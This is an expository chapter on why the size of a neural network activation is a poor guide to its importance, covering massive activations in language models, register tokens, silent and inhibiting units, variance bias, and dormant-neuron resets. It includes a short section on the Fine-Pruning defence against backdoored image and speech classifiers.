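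If activating text is a poor guide to a feature's effect, labels written from that text should be poor guides too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with two kinds of labels based on the model's output. One kind uses the tokens that the feature's direction would promote or suppress, as in the list above. The other uses the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers amplify the feature.

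Each label went through two tests. In the first, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the second, a judge used the label to pick which of three sets of text had been generated with the feature amplified. The other two sets were generated with random features amplified, so a random guess would be correct a third of the time.

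Labels from activating text usually did better on the first test and output-based labels on the second, often by large margins. Combining both kinds of information gave the best results overall, but the judge was still right only about 66 per cent of the time for features of the residual stream and 45 to 50 per cent for features of the feed-forward layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Paulo and others (2024), who found that features whose labels fit their activating text well tended to do slightly worse when tested by the effect of amplifying them.

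What activates a feature is still often related to how the feature affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features, and the output label was a broader version of the input label for another 23 per cent. For a further 23 per cent, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13 per cent there was no clear connection. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, which may have made agreement look more common than it is.

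They also used output labels to find inputs that would activate "dead" features, which had never activated on a large text dataset. They wrote prompts based on the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. In the residual stream, 62 per cent of the dead features activated on at least one prompt, but only 9.1 per cent did in the feed-forward layers. The test was generous, because it allowed up to 1,600 prompts per feature and counted any activation as a success. The result still suggests that a feature's effect on the output can help predict what activates it, at least in the residual stream.

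A feature's response to inputs is too loosely connected to its effect on the output for choosing features by their activations alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines the common practice of ranking features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour and steering with the highest-ranked ones. Across several tasks and steering methods, this was not the best way to choose features. Sparse autoencoders often split one concept among several features, and features whose directions were close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. The paper therefore suggests adding these neighbouring features to the ones selected by the ranking.

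## Large activations that carry no information about the input

Unit A has the largest activation in the toy network, but its value is 10 for every picture, so you can't use it to tell a striped picture from a plain one. However large an activation is, it carries information about the input only if it varies between inputs.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Zero ablation and mean ablation give very different results for a constant unit. Suppose we replace each unit's activation first with zero and then with its mean, each time averaging the absolute change in the car score over the four pictures.

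| Unit | Mean activation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |

Zero ablation takes B from 8 to 0 on the two striped pictures, which lowers each score by 0.4, and changes nothing on the other two. Mean ablation moves B by 4 on all four pictures, which changes each score by 0.2. The average change across the four pictures is 0.2 for both methods. For A, the two methods differ as much as they can, because A equals its mean on every picture and mean ablation therefore changes nothing. Mean ablation has the largest effect for C, then B, then A, which is the reverse of their order by size.

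Zero ablation shows what happens if someone deletes a unit and leaves the rest of the network alone. Without A, every car score would fall by 10, and if the network also scored other labels, many cars might become trucks. Mean ablation shows how much the output depends on the unit's differences between inputs. Someone could delete A, change the constant in the formula from −10 to 0, and get the same four scores as before. (Some pruning methods replace constant channels by biases for this reason.)

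For a unit that adds va to the score, where the activation a has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared effect of zero ablation is

$$\mathbb{E}[(va)^2] = v^2\mu^2 + v^2\sigma^2.$$

Mean ablation leaves only the second term. The two terms are 100 and 0 for A, and 25 and 25 for C. If zeroing a unit does great damage but fixing it at its mean does none, the network relies on the unit's usual level but not on its variation.

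Mean ablation can set an activation to a value it never takes, the same weakness that Ferrando and colleagues point out in zero ablation. For example, B is always 8 or 0, but its mean is 4.

### Massive activations in language models

Large language models contain real examples of unit A. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values in the residual stream are far larger than all the others. They count an activation as massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer.

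In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations in a layer, and at most four were massive. The massive activations always occurred in entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and stayed almost unchanged until layer 30. Some other models had them only at the first token, while others also had them at commas and at words such as "and" and "of".

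The researchers then changed these values in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run. They measured accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error. (A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.)

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Mean accuracy |
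|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero, the model's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing, while zeroing four median-sized activations did no harm. Fixing the four massive activations at their means over 100 other texts made practically no difference. They conclude that massive activations act as fixed but important biases.

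The largest activation is only approximately fixed. Across those texts, it had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. The standard deviation is under 6 per cent of the mean, but hundreds of times the size of a typical activation. Ranking activations by raw variance would therefore also put this one near the top.

Normalisation explains why the variation matters so little. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, two of them 2,500 and −1,500 and the rest around 0.2. Its length is about 2,915, so RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/2,915, giving about 54.9, −32.9 and 0.004. If both massive entries grow by 5 per cent, the first two results stay the same. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the token was.

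The location of a massive activation does depend on the input, and mean ablation preserves that location. A value of 2,600 in entry 1415 shows that the token is the first in the text or the first full stop or line break, but gives almost no other information about the token.

### Does every model depend on them?

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many more models. They started each text with the special token that marks its beginning, which the 2024 experiments had left out. These are some of the models' perplexities on Wikipedia text.

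| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The last column supports the claim that massive activations are constant. The middle column contradicts the claim that they are always important, since zeroing them ruins Mistral-7B but hardly affects Gemma-3-12B. An activation can therefore be a thousand times larger than the median and meet every criterion for being massive, yet have little effect on the model when zeroed.

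Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. Damage tended to be worse where massive activations rose abruptly in the first layers, stayed level, and fell abruptly at the end. In Falcon-2-11B, the activations grew in several steps instead. But Gemma-7B didn't follow the abrupt pattern either, and its perplexity still rose above 10²⁴.

### How a constant can steer attention

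The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B occur at two tokens, so they can affect predictions at other tokens only through attention. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, weighted by these.

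Sun and colleagues found that most attention scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. This difference is enough for those tokens to receive most of the attention. For example, if one token has a score of 1 and twenty others have −4, the softmax gives the first about 88 per cent of the attention. Xiao and others had already noticed that language models attend heavily to the first token, and called such tokens attention sinks.

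If C is the set of sink tokens, the output at token k splits into two sums:

$$\sum_{i\in C} p_i^k v_i + \sum_{i\notin C} p_i^k v_i,$$

where $p_i^k$ is the share that token i receives and $v_i$ its value vector. The first sum was nearly identical at every token and very similar across inputs, so it works like a bias added to the head's output. As a test, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head, which gave it an explicit bias of this kind. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations. The remedy doesn't work everywhere, though: Owen and colleagues tried it on other models and found it ineffective in some cases.

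A constant activation can also take part in a calculation that depends on the input. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when the earlier tokens contain nothing useful to it, and a sink token can absorb the unneeded weight. The sink's key and value stay the same, but the query determines how much weight the other tokens get. If the sink's share falls from 88 to 20 per cent, for example, their combined share rises from 12 to 80 per cent.

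*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this account. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Training set-up | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
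| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |

The sinks almost disappeared in models with a gate that could strengthen or weaken each head directly. With an extra normalisation step instead, the sinks remained, but massive activations shrank to about a seventh of their usual size. So massive activations help to create attention sinks in standard models, but sinks can form without them. This does not contradict the finding that Llama models use massive activations to create sinks.

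The largest activation in these models ranged from 153 to 38,470 and had almost no relation to how well the models predicted text. This is consistent with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B under ablation, which measures how much a trained network depends on a value its later layers have adapted to. Retraining tests whether a network could have learned the task without that value, and these results show that it could.

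### Where the large values come from

In Llama 3 8B, massive activations start with a few neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 2. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) zeroed the incoming weights of five of these neurons. Those weights are only about 0.0005 per cent of the model's parameters, but average accuracy fell from 73.0 to 39.4 per cent. When they kept those five neurons and zeroed the incoming weights of all the others in that layer, accuracy was still 71.0 per cent.

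*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the same path in more detail in Qwen3-4B. The first token looks ordinary until layer 7, where the normalisation step and the feed-forward block together amplify it several hundredfold. The residual stream then carries the large values forward, pointing in nearly the same direction for every input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or a few blocks near the end cancel these large values by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

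They also explain how an ordinary-looking token can produce such large values. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block's output at an affected entry k is approximately

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (s\cdot h)^2,$$

where h is the normalised input, s a direction shared by all the affected entries, and $\lambda_k$ a large constant. An input twice as well aligned with s gives an output four times as large. Because s is shared, the ratio between two affected entries is always $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$, which is why normalisation turns different tokens into nearly the same vector.

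The first token aligns with s because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every text. Of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary, 31,887 produced massive activations when placed first, and they rarely did so anywhere else. A label based on the meaning of the most activating tokens would be useless, because the token's position causes the massive activations.

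Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger for massive activations to a single entry in the input to a feed-forward block. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, entry 894 of that input was 8.8 at the first token, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. The block's output then reached about 400. When they fed the block random vectors, massive activations appeared if they swapped the largest value into entry 894, but not if they swapped it into entry 0 or 1742.

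A gated neuron can turn a moderate input into a very large output because it multiplies two totals. If entry 894 has a large value x, and a neuron's two weights on it are g and u, with g positive, the neuron's activation is approximately

$$(gx)(ux) = gu\,x^2.$$

Mao and colleagues dispute the earlier explanation's assumption that the SiLU function leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens. They found this approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. The accounts are otherwise largely consistent. If the shared direction s points mostly along one entry, $s\cdot h$ is roughly that entry's value, and both formulas give a square.

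These large activations may not arise in a single layer in every model. Shi and colleagues report that they do in several model families, but Owen and colleagues describe gradual growth in Phi-2 and OPT. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that two early blocks produce them in Qwen2.5 7B.

### A possible link to robustness

A constant could also make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. A ReLU unit switches on or off where its total crosses zero, and the distance from an input x to that boundary is

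$$\frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

A unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias has a weighted sum of −0.1 for the input (0.5, −0.5). This input is 0.1 from the boundary where the unit switches on, so a small change to the input could switch it on. For the input (50, −0.5), the distance to the boundary is 29.6, so no small change could switch the unit off.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations have this effect throughout a network. In several kinds of network, large activations and resistance to adversarial attacks grew at about the same time during training. Adversarial attacks are small changes to the input designed to alter a prediction. The researchers then zeroed the largest activations in three trained models and, as a control, the same number of random ones.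 "Consistency" is the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack left unchanged.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | None | 71.88% | 39.84% |
| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% |
| Small GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% |
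| | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% |

The random control shows that zeroing a few randomly chosen activations doesn't do the same damage. But zeroing a massive activation changes it far more than zeroing a typical one, so the control doesn't match the size of the change. Accuracy on unaltered inputs also fell sharply, and a network that no longer works properly may be easy to disturb for many reasons. Mean ablation, which fixes the massive activations at their means, would be a better test. If their constant level provides the protection, as the theory implies, consistency should survive.

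The theory also leaves out attention and normalisation layers. In the GPT and Pythia models, large activations occurred at every token, not just the first, so the result may not carry over to Llama 2. The robustness and bias accounts can both be true, because a constant value can direct attention and also keep later neurons away from their boundaries.

These values may be useful without being ideal. Shi and colleagues masked some of the entries that normalisation amplifies most, which made the first token's direction less fixed. Scores for a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B rose on five benchmarks, though by less than one percentage point on each.

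### High-norm patches and register tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each as a token. It usually adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in many of these models a few patches have far longer vectors than the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had an L2 norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent were above 150.

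These high-norm patches were mostly in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. Linear probes recovered less about the patch itself from them than from ordinary patches. The probes identified a high-norm patch's position correctly 22.8 per cent of the time, against 41.7 per cent for an ordinary patch. But they recovered more about the whole picture from high-norm patches. A probe given one high-norm patch identified the model of a car correctly 85.2 per cent of the time, against 10.8 per cent for a probe given one ordinary patch.

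Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. They therefore trained models with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patches disappeared, and DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent.

Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret the same tokens as biases. They found massive activations in the patches of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP, setting these activations to zero greatly reduced accuracy, but setting them to their means barely reduced it. In DINOv2 models trained with registers, they replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, so the registers carried no information about the current image. ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3 to 86.2 per cent in one model and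 stayed at 87.0 per cent in the largest.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a probe shows whether a token contains information, while mean ablation shows whether the network needs that information for the task. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that registers contain information about the image too. A probe on one register classified 83.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 73.3 per cent for a patch at the centre. Registers can therefore contain a good summary of the image that the classifier hardly uses. The mean ablation covered only ImageNet classification, though, and other tasks might depend on that summary.

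Designers can also make registers carry information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model for sequences of images that adds registers to every frame, uses them to exchange information between frames, and keeps them for later tasks. Because this model's design depends on registers, we can't conclude from it what they do in DINOv2.

Jiang and colleagues also found the neurons that create high-norm patches. In the image model OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active at these patches. The researchers could move the large norms anywhere in the picture, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the neurons' highest activations to chosen patches and zeroing them elsewhere. Zeroing the neurons everywhere reduced performance on ImageNet by about 20 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent when the researchers moved the activations to an extra blank token outside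 the picture, so the network needed the large values somewhere, but not in any particular part of the image.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the role of these neurons is unrelated to any particular image feature. Someone who labelled them by their most activating patches would probably call them detectors of blank walls and sky.

How common high-norm patches are depends partly on the definition. Darcet and colleagues set their threshold by hand at 150, between two clearly separate groups of norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2 per cent of norms in each model. This makes models with different scales comparable, but it also labels 2 per cent of patches as high-norm in a model whose norms form a single smooth group.

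### Why norm-based maps of an image mislead

Zagoruyko and Komodakis map a network's activations by adding them up at each position. In a vision transformer with high-norm patches, such a map is brightest on patches of empty background, such as wall or sky. These patches have lost much of their own content, so their brightness doesn't mean that the background matters to the network's output.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated that loss with pictures in which written words mislead CLIP about the object. When they moved the large norms onto the patches containing the writing, the share of successful attacks fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent. A norm-based map would then show the words as the brightest part of the picture, even though they now rarely changed the label.

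Attention maps have the same problem, because the class token attends strongly to high-norm patches. The problem also harms methods that use a model's internal features to locate objects. With DINOv2, one such method found the right object in 35.3 per cent of pictures in a standard collection, and in 55.4 per cent when Darcet and colleagues trained the model with registers. With OpenCLIP, registers lowered the result slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent.

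Registers make attention maps much cleaner, but a clean map can leave out most of the attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the class token gives most of its last-layer attention to a single register. A map of the image can't show that share because the register has no position in the image.

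## Small or silent activations that matter

Deleting the units with the smallest average activations would remove unit C from the toy network, and the car score would then hardly depend on the picture. An important unit can have a small average activation for four reasons.

- The unit has a large outgoing weight. C averages only 0.25, but its outgoing weight of 20 turns an activation of 0.5 into 10 points of car score.
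- The unit fires rarely, meaning that it is zero on nearly every input and large on a few. A unit that is 10 on one picture in a thousand has a mean of 0.01, a twenty-fifth of C's. With an outgoing weight of 1, it still adds 10 points on that one picture.
- The unit's silence is informative. When C is 0, the picture has no wheel, and the car score is 10 points lower than it would be with one.
- The computation takes up little of the variance, the variation in activations between inputs. In the toy network, B accounts for 99.6 per cent of the total variance of the activations and C for 0.4 per cent. But C accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variance of the car score.

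One unit can combine several of these, as C does.

### What a zero contributes

On the picture with neither stripes nor a wheel, units B and C both have an activation of 0. Their contributions to the car score depend on the baseline, because a unit's contribution is its outgoing weight times the difference between its activation and the baseline. C contributes 20 × (0 − 0) = 0 against a baseline of zero, and 20 × (0 − 0.25) = −5 against its mean activation of 0.25.

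| Unit | Activation | Contribution from zero | Contribution from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | | 10 | −5.2 |

Both columns are correct. The contributions measured from zero add up to 10, and the constant of −10 in the formula brings the score to 0. The contributions measured from the means add up to −5.2, which is this picture's score of 0 minus the average score of 5.2. C's inactivity is nearly the whole reason this picture scores below average, but the contributions measured from zero don't show this.

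A zero is most informative in a unit that is usually active. C is 0 on half of the pictures, so a zero rules out half of the possibilities, which is one bit of information. The unit that fires on one picture in a thousand is silent on the other 999, and each of those zeros carries about 0.0014 bits. When it is silent, its contribution measured against its mean is only −0.01, so a unit that rarely fires matters mainly when it does.

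Gradient times activation always assigns a silent unit a score of zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes that multiplying an input by its gradient likewise implicitly measures from a reference of all zeros. The paper recommends choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, it uses an all-zero image because the background is zero. For DNA sequences, one option is to use several shuffled versions of each sequence as references and average the results.

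A silent ReLU unit also blocks the gradient to everything before it. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two inputs whose reference values are 0. At the reference, a ReLU unit has an activation of 2 and the output is 0.5. When both inputs are −1, the unit is silent and the output falls to 0.1. The gradient with respect to both inputs is zero, although they caused the drop. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, divides the drop of 0.4 between them, giving about −0.13 to one and −0.27 to the other.

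DeepLIFT can do this because it replaces the slope at the current point with the ratio of two differences,

$$m = \frac{y - y^0}{z - z^0},$$

where z is the unit's total, y its activation, and $z^0$ and $y^0$ their values on the reference input. If the total falls from 2 to −1, ReLU's output falls from 2 to 0. The slope at −1 is 0, but the ratio is 2/3.

Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained two particular patterns. In the example they plotted, gradient times input missed one of the patterns and DeepLIFT found both.

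### Units that something switches off

A silence can also have a cause that is visible in the picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study neurons that encode an absence, which they define as neurons whose activation falls when a concept is added to the input. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and some other source of positive input to keep it active the rest of the time. A simple example is

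$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2\,\text{dog} - 3\,\text{spaniel}),$$

where "dog" is 1 for any dog and "spaniel" is 1 if the dog has a spaniel's snout. The activation is 2 for an Irish setter. It is 0 for a spaniel, whose total is −1, and also 0 for a picture of a car, whose total is 0.

This inhibition makes it hard to identify the stimuli that affect the neuron from either its highest or its lowest activations. The pictures that activate it most show dogs without spaniel snouts, and nobody looking at them would notice that the snouts are missing. At the low end, ReLU outputs zero both when a spaniel switches the neuron off and when the picture contains nothing relevant. Hesse and colleagues point out that Oikarinen and Weng's explanations of the whole activation range have this second problem when they start from activations after ReLU.

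They propose two changes to existing methods. One is to look for the input that minimizes the neuron's total before ReLU, which for this neuron would show a spaniel's snout. The other is to calculate the attribution for a class on pictures of other classes. The "Irish setter" score's dependence on spaniel snouts is visible only in pictures that contain one, where the snout gets a negative attribution. Attributions can be noisy, so a negative value suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network encodes the absence of a feature.

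The researchers tested both changes on a small network they had built by hand, so they knew how it worked. Its output rises with left-to-right motion and falls with right-to-left motion. Ordinary attribution and the most activating examples did not reveal the decrease, but the modified versions did.

### Units that fire only on a trigger

Backdoors are an extreme case of rare firing. Someone plants a backdoor in a network during training so that the network misclassifies inputs with a certain trigger but behaves normally on all others. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three published backdoors, in a face recogniser, a spoken-digit recogniser and a traffic-sign detector. The trigger for the face recogniser was a particular pair of sunglasses. In the face and speech networks, the paper confirmed an earlier finding that triggers activate units that are dormant on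 clean inputs.

Their defence uses that difference. It runs the network on clean inputs, records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer, and deletes channels in increasing order of that average. It stops when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by more than 4 per cent.

The defence removed channels in roughly three phases. It first removed channels that were active on neither clean nor triggering inputs, and nothing changed. It then removed channels that only the trigger activated, and the backdoor stopped working. After that, it began to remove channels needed for accuracy on clean inputs. The backdoors' success rates dropped sharply once 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's channels had been removed, when accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level.

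In fine-pruning, the defender trains the network a little further on clean data after pruning it. The table gives the share of inputs containing the trigger on which each backdoor still succeeded. For traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a success, and the rate is relative to the accuracy on clean inputs.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Further training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
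| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

With both pruning and further training, accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 97.8 per cent for faces, fell from 99.0 to 98.8 per cent for digits and rose from 84.9 to 87.3 per cent for traffic signs. If clean and triggering inputs activate the same units, pruning alone cannot separate the two behaviours, so the defence depends on the further training.

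Further training alone did little to remove the backdoor from the traffic-sign network. Liu and colleagues explain that a ReLU unit that is silent on all the clean data receives no gradient from it, so training doesn't change the unit's weights. When the data contain no trigger, neither activation-based nor gradient-based measures can detect the unit.

How well a channel's average activation reflects its importance depends on which inputs are averaged. The backdoor's channels have almost no importance on clean data, but they decide the output on inputs that contain the trigger. The defender wants to remove these channels, but the same procedure would also delete a channel that recognised a rare, legitimate road sign, because its average activation would be small too.

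### Computations with a small share of the variance

A more representative dataset would not help with the last of the four reasons, because a computation can account for little of a network's activity even when the network uses it on every input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several unrelated properties of an input, with a separate output for each.

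In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, so changing any one of those four changes the answer. The remaining entries were noise. A four-layer network learned both properties perfectly, including on new inputs.

The researchers then looked at the last layer before the outputs. From there on, both properties have the same role, because the network only has to read off one yes-or-no answer for each. For a property f, they measured the share of the layer's variance that f explains:

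$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x) - \hat{\phi}_f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x) - \bar{\phi}\rVert^2}$$

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations for input x, $\bar{\phi}$ is its average over all inputs, and $\hat{\phi}_f(x)$ is the best linear prediction of φ(x) using only the value of f. If f is a yes-or-no property, the prediction is the average vector over all inputs with the same answer as x.

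*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) revisits the experiment and reports that the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. Both answers were equally common, so a tenfold difference in variance means that the "yes" and "no" averages were about three times further apart for the easy property. The output layer can compensate with weights about three times as large in the hard property's direction. This is C's situation again, except that the small signal is spread over many units.

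The network used the small signal. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" on one property, then added or subtracted multiples of it. They could flip the network's answer for that property on every test input, and only extremely large changes affected its answer for the other property. Flipping the answer for the hard property took a smaller change than flipping the answer for the easy one.

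A common way to simplify a layer is to keep only its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. When the researchers kept two components, the network still identified the easy property perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. A plot of the top two would show two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and someone looking at it might conclude that the network computed nothing else.

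Single units showed the same imbalance. Most responded to the easy property, and Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report that even units with information about the hard property tended to vary more with the easy one. A label based on what most changes such a unit's activation would therefore name only the easy property.

Two causes explain most of the gap. First, networks learn easy properties before hard ones, and whatever they learn first tends to get more of the variance. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a hard property in several ways, each with different intermediate steps. $R_f^2$ counts only the variance explained by the final answer, so it misses some of the variance from those steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first and also counted variance explained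 by any pattern of the four relevant entries.

Rarity lowers the share as well. Properties that were present in 10 per cent of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent, although the network learned all of them perfectly. Part of this is arithmetic. If a property is present in a share p of inputs, and its "yes" and "no" averages are a distance d apart, it accounts for a variance of

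$$p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

For the same d, a property present in 10 per cent of inputs accounts for 0.09d² of the variance, and one present in half of them accounts for 0.25d², nearly three times as much.

Properties that are easier to learn often, but not always, account for more of the variance in a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in several kinds of network, including transformers. But in residual image networks trained on pictures of single objects, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In small networks trained with Adam and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the harder property ended up with slightly more variance. A property's share of the variance is therefore not a reliable measure of its difficulty or its importance.

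Lampinen and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may have the same bias. They are trained to reconstruct activations with a small squared error, and missing a low-variance property adds little to that error.

### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. Some researchers in this field use small activations to decide which units to reset during training. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score neuron i in layer ℓ by dividing its average absolute activation by the average for the whole layer:

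$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lvert h_i^{\ell}(x)\rvert}{\frac{1}{H^{\ell}}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lvert h_k^{\ell}(x)\rvert}$$

$H^{\ell}$ is the number of neurons in the layer. The scores in a layer average 1. (The paper's text says they add up to 1, which doesn't match the formula.) A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ.

In DQN, an agent that plays Atari games, the share of neurons with a score of exactly zero rose steadily during training. The main cause seems to be that the agent's training targets depend on its own estimates and so keep changing. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell, but it rose when they kept shuffling the labels. Dormant neurons tended to stay dormant, and deleting them during training did not hurt the agent.

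Their remedy, ReDo, checks every layer for dormant neurons at regular intervals. It gives each one new random incoming weights, drawn as they were at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If the neuron was completely silent, the network's output doesn't change, and the neuron can start learning again. ReDo prevented the collapse in DQN's performance that otherwise occurred with more training updates per step of play. Performance collapsed when the researchers instead reset random neurons or those with the highest scores.

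These results are good evidence for using size to judge importance at the very bottom of the range. A neuron that is zero on a set of inputs contributes nothing on them, whatever its outgoing weights. But Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for most of their tests of ReDo, because it worked better than 0 or 0.025, and a neuron with a score of 0.1 is not silent. They expect such neurons to matter less than very active ones, but accept that these neurons could affect the output.

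In the toy network, the mean activations of A, B and C are 10, 4 and 0.25. Dividing each by their average, 4.75, gives scores of 2.1, 0.84 and 0.05. ReDo with a threshold of 0.1 would reset C and keep the other two, and every picture with a wheel would lose 10 points.

### Gradients instead of activations

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, found that ReDo works poorly in more complex networks. They tested BRO-net, an agent with residual connections and normalisation layers, on a task where a simulated dog learns to walk. ReDo failed to reset many neurons that had nearly stopped learning, and reset many that were still learning but had small activations at that moment.

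Three features of modern networks can make the size of an activation misleading. When several branches merge before the activation function, the merged value doesn't show what each branch contributed. With functions such as leaky ReLU, a value near zero no longer means that a neuron has switched off. Normalisation layers rescale values across a whole layer, so the size of one value depends on the others.

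Their alternative, GraMa, keeps the form of the dormant-neuron score but replaces activations with gradients of the training loss L:

$$G_i^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert \nabla_{h_i^{\ell}} L(x)\rVert}{\frac{1}{H^{\ell}}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert \nabla_{h_k^{\ell}} L(x)\rVert}$$

Training computes these gradients anyway, so the score costs little. ReGraMa then resets the neurons with low scores as ReDo does.

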